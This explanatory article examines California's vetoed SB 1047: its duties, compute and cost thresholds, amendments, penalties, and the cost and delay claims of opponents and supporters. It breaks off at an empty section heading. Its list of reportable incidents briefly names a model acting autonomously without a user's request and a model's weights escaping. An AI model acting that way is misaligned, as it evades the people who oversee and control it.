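# What California's SB 1047 would have cost AI developers, and whether it would have slowed them

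## What would SB 1047 have required, and of whom?

California's Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill. The Assembly passed the final version on August 28, 2024, the Senate followed the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted parts of his veto message in its analysis of a successor bill. Newsom agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols before a catastrophe happened, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

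The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version that both houses approved and sent to the governor. It differs in important ways from the drafts that circulated earlier that year.

Nearly every duty in the bill refers to "critical harm", which covers four kinds of harm. The first is mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the model carries out or gives precise instructions for. The third is harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth is any other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity. The definition excludes harm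 from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources, and harm done by a larger piece of software to which the model made no material contribution.

### The duties, in the order a developer would meet them

The bill's longest list of requirements applied before training began. The developer would have needed cybersecurity protections suited to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

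The developer also had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, the bill's central document. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It had to identify a testing procedure for the model and modified versions of it, and describe in detail how the tests dealt with changes that someone might make after training. It also had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for amending the protocol. Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state Attorney General, who could ask for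 the full version.

No official had to approve the protocol. The developer wrote it, published it, and could start training the same afternoon.

Developers could not have finished some items on the pre-training list before training began. They would have had to review the protocol every year, publish material changes within 30 days, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was publicly available plus five years. By the first day of training, they could only have arranged to do these things.

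A shorter list fell due before the developer used or released the model, and "use" was broad. It took in any purpose not exclusively related to training the model, evaluating it reasonably, or complying with the law. A company that let its engineers write product code with an unreleased model would have crossed that line, even if no customer ever touched the model. Before crossing it, the developer had to do four things:

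- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record the tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing procedure;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, back to the model.

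The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model or using it internally if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Within 30 days of the first such use or release, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would be insufficient, and describe how the signing officer had verified compliance. A modified version of the model needed no new statement if the original already had one.

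The developer would have had to report an AI safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. The listed events were autonomous behavior that no user had requested, theft or escape of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use to cause critical harm. These events counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so a developer would not have had to report a chatbot doing something odd but harmless.

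Each year, the developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards and procedures, review the protocol, and submit a new statement of compliance while the model remained in use. From January 1, 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had complied. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, listed any noncompliance, and assessed the company's internal controls. The developer would then have published a redacted version of the auditor's report.

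| Duty | Deadline | Precondition? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | Before training | Yes, for training |
| Capability for a full shutdown | Before training | Yes, for training |
| Safety and security protocol, with senior staff responsible for it | Before training | Yes, for training |
| Publish the redacted protocol and send it to the Attorney General | Before training; within 30 days of a material change | Yes for the first version, no for updates |
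| Assess whether the model can cause critical harm | Before internal use or release | Yes, for use and release |
| Record tests and results for replication | Before internal use or release, "as and when reasonably possible" | Yes, for use and release |
| Safeguards, and means of tracing the model's actions | Before internal use or release | Yes, for use and release |
| No use or release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | At all times | Yes: a ban for as long as the risk lasts |
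| Statement of compliance | Within 30 days after first use or release, then yearly | No |
| Report of an AI safety incident | Within 72 hours | No |
| Review of the protocol and re-evaluation of safeguards | Yearly | No |
| Third-party audit and published report | Yearly, from January 1, 2026 | No |
| Whistleblower notices and anonymous reporting channel | Continuous | No |

The requirements in the last row would have involved a fair amount of administration. A company would have had to give employees and contractors an anonymous way to report violations internally, send anyone who used it a monthly update on the investigation, show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, and keep the records for seven years.

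The bill would also have placed duties on cloud providers. Anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify each customer that used enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut the customer's machines down. A cluster running at exactly that rate would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

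### Penalties and start dates

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the large fines for developers applied only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for any later violation it was 30 percent. For a model that only just met the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, regardless of the developer's revenue.

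In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the rule as allowing fines only where a failure to take reasonable care led to critical harm, and only court orders otherwise. The enrolled bill is somewhat harsher, because it sets no minimum amount for property harm and allows fines for imminent danger before any harm has occurred. Still, a company that published an updated protocol two weeks late, causing no harm or danger, would have faced at most a court order and legal costs.

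Cluster operators and auditors would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million in total for related violations. Retaliating against a whistleblower would have carried the penalties already in the state's Labor Code. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

The act would have taken effect on January 1, 2025. Its harm-based fines would have applied only to events on or after January 1, 2026, when audits would also have become compulsory. Developers would therefore have had a year of duties without the main penalty. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first round of audits could have gone ahead with only "best practices for auditors" to follow. The agency would also have had to issue safety guidance by that date and update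 the computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

### Which models the bill covered

A "covered model" had to meet two conditions. Its training had to use more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that much computing had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers.) Only computing counted towards the $100 million, not salaries or data purchases. A company that owned its chips would have calculated the cost using the going rental rate instead of its own expenses.

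A company could also become the developer of a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, meaning that it trained the finished model further on additional data, if it used at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Fine-tuning below that threshold produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's tests and safeguards had to take derivatives into account. The clause on light fine-tuning is clumsy, and on one literal reading it covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Mowshowitz gives what is surely the intended meaning, which is that the original developer remains responsible unless the fine-tuning reaches the threshold, in which case the company doing it becomes responsible. A startup that built a product on somebody else's model therefore had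 no developer duties unless its fine-tuning reached that scale.

How the two main conditions interact is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a chip delivers 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a round figure for the hardware of 2024. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

$100 million ÷ 69.4 million chip-hours ≈ $1.44 per chip-hour

If chips rent for more than $1.44 an hour, every model past 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so only the number of operations matters. If they rent for less, a developer can pass 10^26 operations and still be outside the bill, so the cost determines whether the bill applies. The two thresholds are equivalent when one dollar of rented computing buys 10^18 operations.

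In 2024 people treated the two figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, as roughly the same. That July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million. Wiener's office said in a press release on the California State Senate website that models at the threshold would cost more than $100 million. The second description fits the arithmetic better at any rental price above $1.44.

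The same calculation can be done with prices and measured training speeds from 2026. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on software for training large models, reports speeds for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's H100 chip and its successors, the GB200 and GB300.

| Speed per chip (operations per second) | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Rental price at which 10^26 costs $100 million |
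|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 (round figure) | 69.4 million | $1.44 |
| 3.68×10^14 (H100) | 75.5 million | $1.32 |
| 1.048×10^15 (GB200) | 26.5 million | $3.77 |
| 1.233×10^15 (GB300) | 22.5 million | $4.44 |

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two rental prices for the H100 in mid-October. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices, 10^26 operations cost about $207 million or $266 million, at least twice the bill's dollar threshold. The operation count therefore determines whether a model trained on H100s is covered, and rents would have to fall by about half before the dollar threshold became the deciding test.

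The margin is narrower on newer chips. The GB200 is almost three times as fast as the H100, so the dollar threshold would bind if it rented for less than $3.77 an hour, only about 1.4 times the H100's transaction price. Rents have lately been falling, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in late 2026. The speeds in the table come from benchmarks that force work to spread evenly across the model, so a real training run would probably need more hours and cost more. The H100 figure relies on 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit arithmetic, and the bill counted all operations equally, whatever their precision.

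Chip rental prices would have had to fall much further before the cost condition mattered for fine-tuning. At 4×10^14 operations per second, 3×10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost more than $10 million unless chips rent for less than 48 cents an hour. In practice, the number of operations alone would have determined whether fine-tuning met the threshold.

As computing got cheaper, which models the bill covered would have depended more on the $100 million threshold and less on the operations threshold. The agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million, which would have risen each year with inflation. Only the legislature could otherwise have changed that figure, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out about an earlier draft with the same amount. A company that never spent that much on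 the computing for one model would have stayed outside the main threshold, however efficient its training became.

The thresholds were less clear than their round numbers suggest, because the text has no rules for what to count as training. Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 operations on a model's initial training and another 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) afterwards. The total exceeds the bill's computing threshold, but neither part does on its own. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists several such gaps in laws that use thresholds. It most emphasizes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher's training does not count, an expensive project can look cheap. The paper cites the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which excludes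 the computing behind another model that helped to produce it.

Casper and colleagues also recommend that a law's duties apply to any project that passes either a cost threshold or a computing threshold, whereas SB 1047 required both. Their reasoning has less force here because it concerns projects that cost a lot but use little computing, for instance because people wrote the training data by hand. SB 1047 did not count such costs. Its cost threshold covered only spending on computing, so it largely measured the same thing as the computing threshold.

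The other weakness was timing. The most demanding duties applied before training began, so a developer had to predict whether a run would cross the threshold. Most could, since training runs that cost at least $100 million are planned in advance. But a run planned for 9×10^25 operations that went on long enough to cross the threshold would have become covered after the deadline for the pre-training duties had passed. The 2025 committee analysis shows legislators dealing with this problem in the successor bill, SB 53, which directed the Attorney General to consider whether a company could tell in advance that the rules would apply to it.

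### How many developers that meant

As of 2024, probably no developer had released a covered model. The Assembly committee's June 2024 analysis said the bill targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Later estimates listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing used to train AI models, support this. The largest estimates for 2024 releases are about 3.8×10^25 operations each, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is well under half the threshold. A few models from that year, such as OpenAI's o1, have no estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is also below the bill's dollar threshold.

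The first model known to have exceeded the bill's compute threshold was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It was released in February 2025 and trained with roughly 4.6×10^26 operations. Since training comes before release, xAI was probably past the threshold, or close to it, around the end of 2024, so the bill would have covered one developer at about the time it took effect.

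In the same study, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. A single company may have several of these models, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) is a better guide to the number of developers. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI business) as the five with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. All five have probably trained at least one model that would qualify, though the public evidence is uneven. The estimates for the Grok models are solid, but Epoch AI marks its figure of 1.5×10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Anthropic also publishes the safety framework that SB 53 requires of frontier developers, which suggests that it qualifies, because SB 53 is now law and uses the same threshold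 of 10^26 operations. A fair count for late 2026 is about five companies, plus perhaps a few in the United States and China whose training runs are of a size outsiders cannot estimate.

These companies far exceed the bill's minimum. According to Epoch AI's figures, the largest publicly known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations. A run of that size on H100s would cost a little over $1 billion at October 2026 transaction prices, so the maximum fine would be about $100 million for a first violation and $310 million for a later one.

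### Cost is not the same as delay

A legal duty can cost a company money without delaying its work, but people arguing about SB 1047 often conflated the two. Some of the bill's costs would have been largely one-off: building the shutdown capability, writing the first protocol, and setting up the anonymous reporting channel. The developer could have reused most of that work for its next model. Other costs would have recurred every year, chiefly the audit, the reviews and the signed statement. The assessment before use or release would have been a cost for each model. A company with a large enough budget could have paid for all of this, including the staff, without changing its schedule.

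A law can hold up a project only by requiring something to be complete before the next step may begin. The third column of the table of duties therefore matters more than the number of duties in judging whether SB 1047 would have slowed developers. The audit attracted a lot of attention, but the bill would not have required developers to complete it before taking any other step.

Even a precondition causes no delay if the developer can meet it while something slower is going on. Project planners call the chain of steps that sets a project's finish date the critical path, and extra work postpones the finish only if it lengthens that chain. Take a release that needs both safety tests and launch preparations, which run side by side:

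- Tests take four weeks and preparations six. A new record-keeping duty adds a week to the tests, and the launch date does not move.
- Tests take six weeks and preparations four. The same duty moves the launch back by a week.

The same law can therefore delay one developer by a week and another not at all, depending on which part of the work was already the slowest. The delay can also depend on who does the extra work. If a lawyer spends a month on the statement of compliance, that adds expense but doesn't hold up the model. If the work instead takes a month from one of the few engineers who can run the dangerous-capability tests, and the next model is waiting for those tests, the duty delays the release even though it gives no one the legal power to stop it.

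## How did amendments change the burden before the final vote?

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, and many predictions that it would halt or delay AI development concerned wording that was removed before the final vote. Some of these objections continued to circulate after the relevant clauses were gone. In August, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* quoted an open letter in which the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. That fear made sense under an early clause that covered any model performing as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, however cheap such performance later became, but the legislature had struck that clause on June 5.

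Some amendments removed a delay but raised a cost, and a few of the August changes made the bill stricter.

### The limited duty exemption and the catch-22

Early drafts let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model was not dangerous. The bill called this a "positive safety determination" in April and a "limited duty exemption" by June. The developer had to give reasonable assurance that the model did not have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", even after later modification. This meant an ability to enable harms like those the final bill called critical harms. A developer could claim the exemption before training began by signing a certificate under penalty of perjury.

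The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that this was impossible. Its argument had four steps:

1. A developer must decide before training whether the model has hazardous capabilities.
2. The developer can find that out only by testing the model.
3. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
4. The developer may not train the model until it has made the decision.

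The Chamber concluded that developers were in a "perpetual catch-22" and could not train frontier models at all.

The fourth step is wrong. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied in April that a developer had only to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and that "no" was an acceptable answer. The committee expected most developers to answer no. They could still train the model once they had put the required protections in place. The California Legislature's text of June 5 made the determination itself optional, providing that a developer "may" determine whether a model qualifies.

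The second step was also too strong by then. Under the June 5 text, a developer could claim the exemption before training, without running a test, if it predicted that the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a plainly harmless model and be no more capable in general. Few models would have qualified this way, since companies rarely spend $100 million on computing to build something weaker than what already exists. A developer could also test the finished model and claim the exemption then.

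So what happened to a developer that claimed nothing? It had to set up cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety and security protocol, much as in the final bill. But the June 5 text also contained two preconditions that did not survive:

- The developer had to implement all "covered guidance", which meant relevant guidance from a new state regulator and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards body), plus industry best practices.
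- The developer had to refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

The Chamber could have made a better argument by citing the ban on training. A developer would have had to judge the danger of a model that did not yet exist, and could not have trained the model if it failed the test. Most developers could probably have met the test, because it covered only unreasonable risk that remained after safeguards. But the ban could still have legally prevented a training run from starting, and the final bill had no direct equivalent.

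The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June. It accepted the Chamber's complaint, which the Senate committee had rejected, and added that a bill based on the premise that large models are risky should not fully exempt some of them. The same round of amendments deleted the ban on starting training and required developers to consider guidance rather than implement it.

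Removing the exemption would have slightly increased costs, because a developer with a large but harmless model would have had to meet every duty. It would not have changed how fast developers could work, since no one needed the exemption to train a model. Any gain in speed would have come from removing two neighboring clauses at the same time.

### From a certificate before release to a yearly audit

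The June amendments also would have required developers, from January 1, 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was probably the most serious precondition in any draft. An outside auditor could have held up a release by not signing, without going to court.

If a model were ready on March 1 and the audit took eight weeks, the June draft would have made the developer wait until April 26, unless the auditor could start early. The final bill would have let the developer release the model on March 1 and have an auditor check the company's compliance at another time that year. The wait under the June draft could have been longer than the audit, because the state had not yet created an accreditation scheme and a shortage of accredited auditors would have created a queue. The June clause also applied to "using" a model,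 with no exception for work inside the company, and left unclear whether one certificate would cover later versions.

The certificate stayed in the bill for about two weeks. The July 3 version replaced it with a yearly audit, also starting in 2028, and removed the accreditation scheme. The August amendments then moved the start of the audits from 2028 to January 1, 2026.

A developer with a covered model would therefore have paid for audits in 2026 and 2027 that the June draft did not require. From 2028, however, the final bill could have been less burdensome than the June draft, which required a certificate before each model's use or release and another with the developer's yearly filing. A company releasing four covered models a year might have needed four or more certificates under the June draft, but only one audit a year under the final bill. The developer would not have had to wait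 for the audit's result or, as Anthropic noted in a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, adopt the auditor's recommendations.

### The August amendments

The best-known August change removed the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, from the bill. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, issued safety guidance, advised the Attorney General on violations and updated the computing thresholds. Under the July text, it could also have charged fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a special fund, which the Division could spend only with the legislature's approval.

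The July text set no amount for the fees. With so few covered developers, each company's share might have been noticeable. If the Division had cost, say, $10 million a year and five developers had split that equally, each would have owed $2 million a year. The California Legislature's enrolled text has no Division, no power to charge these fees and no fund. The Government Operations Agency would have taken over the thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The bill appropriated no money for that work, so the state budget would presumably have covered the cost.

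Another amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the July text, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to specify, before training, the test results that would be sufficient to show this. The text defined reasonable assurance only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Reasonable care is a familiar standard from negligence law, and the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that existing law already requires everyone to take it.

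The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care matters most when a test gives an unclear result. Under the original standard, a developer might have had to keep testing until it had that assurance, whereas the amended bill would let it stop once it had done what a sensible company would do. The change probably reduced the risk of open-ended delay, though the bill still separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

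The July text also required developers to write the protocol before training began and to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. In a July 23 letter to the legislature, Anthropic called this impractical because training can last several months and a developer cannot specify every later test in advance. The final bill required much the same work, but before use or release instead of before training.

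#### Fines and court orders

Supporters said the August amendments narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, which is true of fines. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for any first violation from 2026 on, even if it had hurt no one. The final bill allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent danger.

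The amendment that did most to reduce the bill's financial risk also opened a new legal route to delay. The July version would have let a court order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final bill no longer listed those orders, but it let the Attorney General seek an injunction, which can stop a release, over any violation, with no such condition. Anthropic considered the final enforcement powers much narrower overall, but said injunctions still left room for overreach.

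The legislature also removed the bill's only criminal penalty, which was for perjury in the certifications. The change would have mattered to the executive who signed them, and perhaps saved some legal review. It would not have sped up a release, because developers would have had up to 30 days after the release to submit the first certification.

#### Use inside the company

In July, the ban on using a dangerous model covered only commercial or public use. The final version, amended in August, also covered internal use.

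The July text required an assessment "before using" a model and made no exception for testing. Anthropic pointed out that someone could read this as barring outside testers from a model until somebody had already tested it, which was a more convincing catch-22 than the Chamber's. The final bill solved this with an exception for evaluation.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Of the companies that the bill would have regulated, Anthropic proposed the most detailed amendments, in a July letter. It wanted the state to require developers to publish a protocol but let them decide its content, and to hold them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between its proposal and the original, and a comparison with the final text supports that description.

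| Request in July | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: the large fines needed harm or imminent danger, but injunctions did not |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let an existing agency only raise the thresholds | Partly: the Division went, but the agency could move the computing thresholds either way, write binding audit rules and issue guidance |
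| Drop the rule that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | No |
| Drop whistleblower duties involving contractors | Partly: contractors no longer needed their own reporting channels, but the developer's had to serve their staff |
| Relax the demand for replicable tests | Partly: due before use or release, not before training |
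| Make clear that testing may precede the assessment | Yes |
| Remove perjury | Yes |
| Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and delete the catch-all category | No, though the duties gave way where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Mostly: the developer also had to send it to the Attorney General, and keep the full version for longer |
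| Treat fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million and 3×10^25 operations |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly: the bill no longer mentioned deletion, but did not adopt the alternative |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No: 72 hours |

The rejected requests mostly concerned administration. The 72-hour deadline, for example, could not have delayed a model by itself, but Anthropic argued from experience with model releases that it would distract the people responding to an incident. The fine-tuning request could have mattered more. If a model cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic's formula would have set the fine-tuning threshold at $100 million. Under the final bill, a company that spent $50 million fine-tuning that model would have taken on a developer's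 full duties if it also passed the operations threshold.

The table below compares the main draft provisions with the final bill.

| Provision | Draft | Final bill | Effect on cost | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Optional, until June | None | Slightly higher | None: training never depended on it |
| Ban on starting training at unreasonable risk | Yes, until June | No | Little | Removed a ground for not starting a run |
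| Safety guidance | Implement before training | Consider | Lower | Removed a precondition |
| Outside auditor | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate | Earlier, but perhaps lower from 2028 | Removed the likeliest cause of delay |
| Details for replicating tests | Before training | Before use or release | Similar | Shifted from training to use and release |
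| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Probably lower | Less risk of open-ended testing |
| Frontier Model Division | Funded by fees | No Division or fees | Lower | Little |
| Large fines | Any violation from 2026 | Only with harm or imminent danger | Lower legal risk | Little |
| Injunctions | Only with harm or imminent danger | Any violation | Higher legal risk | Added a possible cause of delay |
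| Perjury | Criminal penalty | None | Slightly lower | None |
| Ban on use at unreasonable risk | Commercial or public use | Internal use too | Higher | Could hold up internal use |

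## What did opponents and supporters say compliance would cost?

Neither side estimated how much money or how many staff a covered developer would have needed to comply. Opponents predicted high compliance costs, slower innovation and companies leaving California. Supporters answered that the bill mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised. Most of these statements date from June to August 2024, when the legislature was still rewriting the bill, so it matters which draft each author had read.

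### OpenAI's prediction and Wiener's reply

On August 21, 2024, after that month's amendments to the bill, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state (OpenAI, 2024). The bill would probably have regulated OpenAI.

Kwon spent most of the letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He mentioned the safety and security protocol, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected that state bodies would be handling national security risks. He did not identify a duty that would slow OpenAI down, or estimate the delay. The only scarce resource he discussed was government expertise, which he thought states would dilute by competing with federal agencies for staff.

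Kwon supported the claim about departures by citing Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In an August 7 letter published by the committee's Democrats, Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. She cited Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. That decision is evidence that a large developer will keep a product out of a market, but it concerns Europe's rules, and withholding a finished model from one region doesn't necessarily mean the model took longer to build.

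Wiener replied to OpenAI the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office, he said the company had not criticized a single provision. He took this as an acknowledgment that the core duties, safety evaluation and the ability to shut a model down, were reasonable and practical. He was nearly right about the lack of criticism, since OpenAI objected to who would enforce the duties and not to what they required. But his inference was weak, because OpenAI's silence about a duty did not mean it agreed. Kwon did help Wiener's case by writing that the federal government's voluntary safety commitments had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices.

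Wiener also dismissed the warning about departures, saying the technology industry had wrongly made the same prediction about California's data privacy law. He had made the comparison before, at the startup incubator Y Combinator, where he said people had predicted that everyone would leave after the 2018 law and "that did not happen" (CalMatters, 2024). The privacy law's history suggests that companies threaten to leave more often than they do. It is weaker evidence about whether SB 1047 would have slowed developers, because the privacy law did not make anyone finish a safety assessment before using a new model. Wiener added that moving would not help companies avoid the bill, since it applied to any company doing business in California, though some opponents disputed that reading.

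The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. Kwon did not mention a pause in his letter. Even if the report was accurate, pausing an office expansion would not necessarily have delayed the company's models.

### The trade associations

Business groups used stronger language but gave no more detail. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators on August 23, a coalition warned that high compliance costs, legal uncertainty and liability could have a "potentially devastating impact" on the whole AI ecosystem. The coalition acknowledged that recent amendments had dealt with some complaints, such as the perjury penalty, but said most of its main concerns remained.

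Much of the damage the coalition predicted would have fallen on companies with no duties under the bill. It expected developers to stop releasing large models openly for fear of liability for what other people did with them, so startups, small businesses and university researchers would lose the models they built on. Low compliance costs for OpenAI or Google would not refute this argument, because the harm would come from developers withholding models, not from paperwork. The argument does depend on how much liability the final text created, and the coalition exaggerated that by comparing the bill to a law requiring engine makers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their engines. The amended standard was reasonable care, as the coalition itself noted further down.

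NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, also told Newsom in August that the bill would bring "burdensome compliance costs" and leave companies unsure which models it covered. In September, after the final vote, a coalition called the customer checks for cloud providers "industry-killing" in a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). Anthropic had also wanted those checks removed, but for a different reason, arguing in July that they duplicated existing federal requirements. If they did, cloud providers would already have been paying for much of the work.

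The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter of August 22, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. It also reported that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits. The Chamber did not estimate how much of AI's value the bill's duties would prevent or postpone, which would be needed to derive a cost of SB 1047 from these figures. Its most specific warning was that developers of open-source models might find the requirements impossible to meet.

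### Andreessen Horowitz on lawyers and startups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) came closer than the other opponents to explaining what developers would have to pay for. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, it listed the cybersecurity protections, the protocol with its testing procedures, the annual reviews and the outside auditor, and called them expensive and burdensome. It argued that large software companies had plenty of lawyers to handle such duties, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It did not estimate the legal fees or any of the other costs.

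Andreessen Horowitz's letter addressed the July draft, which would have required executives to certify their assessments under penalty of perjury. The firm expected this to raise legal costs because lawyers would advise executives to list every conceivable risk. After the August amendments, the final bill still required a signed statement, but not under penalty of perjury. It kept most of the duties the firm had listed, in amended form.

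A startup would have had to pay for the oversight duties only if it reached the bill's thresholds for training or fine-tuning. This is a bigger problem for the firm's argument, which was about startups. The firm conceded that the duties might look simple to a large, established company. A developer at the main threshold would have spent $100 million on computing for a single model, so its legal fees would have had to reach $1 million to equal one percent of that cost.

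Andreessen Horowitz disagreed that the threshold kept startups out, and offered two pieces of evidence:

- Many AI startups, including several that it funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a company's total funding has to cover several models as well as salaries and data, whereas the threshold counted only the computing for one model.
- At least three existing models exceeded 3×10^25 operations, and the number that the bill covered would probably triple within a year. That was only the fine-tuning threshold. The firm's examples included Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which those companies had trained from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied. None of the three is known to have reached it.

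In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz also argued that American technology companies had usually been free to research and develop until they put a product on the market, and that SB 1047 would regulate them before that, even if they never sold the model. The bill would indeed have imposed duties before training and before internal use. Those duties could have caused delays, though the firm did not say how long they might last.

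As evidence of companies leaving California, the firm cited decisions by Apple, HP and Tesla to move their headquarters or build major sites outside the state, all made before the bill. It also said that Apple and Meta were keeping AI products out of the European Union because of its regulations. The article it cited about Apple attributed a possible delay to the EU's "big tech law", which is not an AI safety law.

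### Meta, Google and the open-source objection

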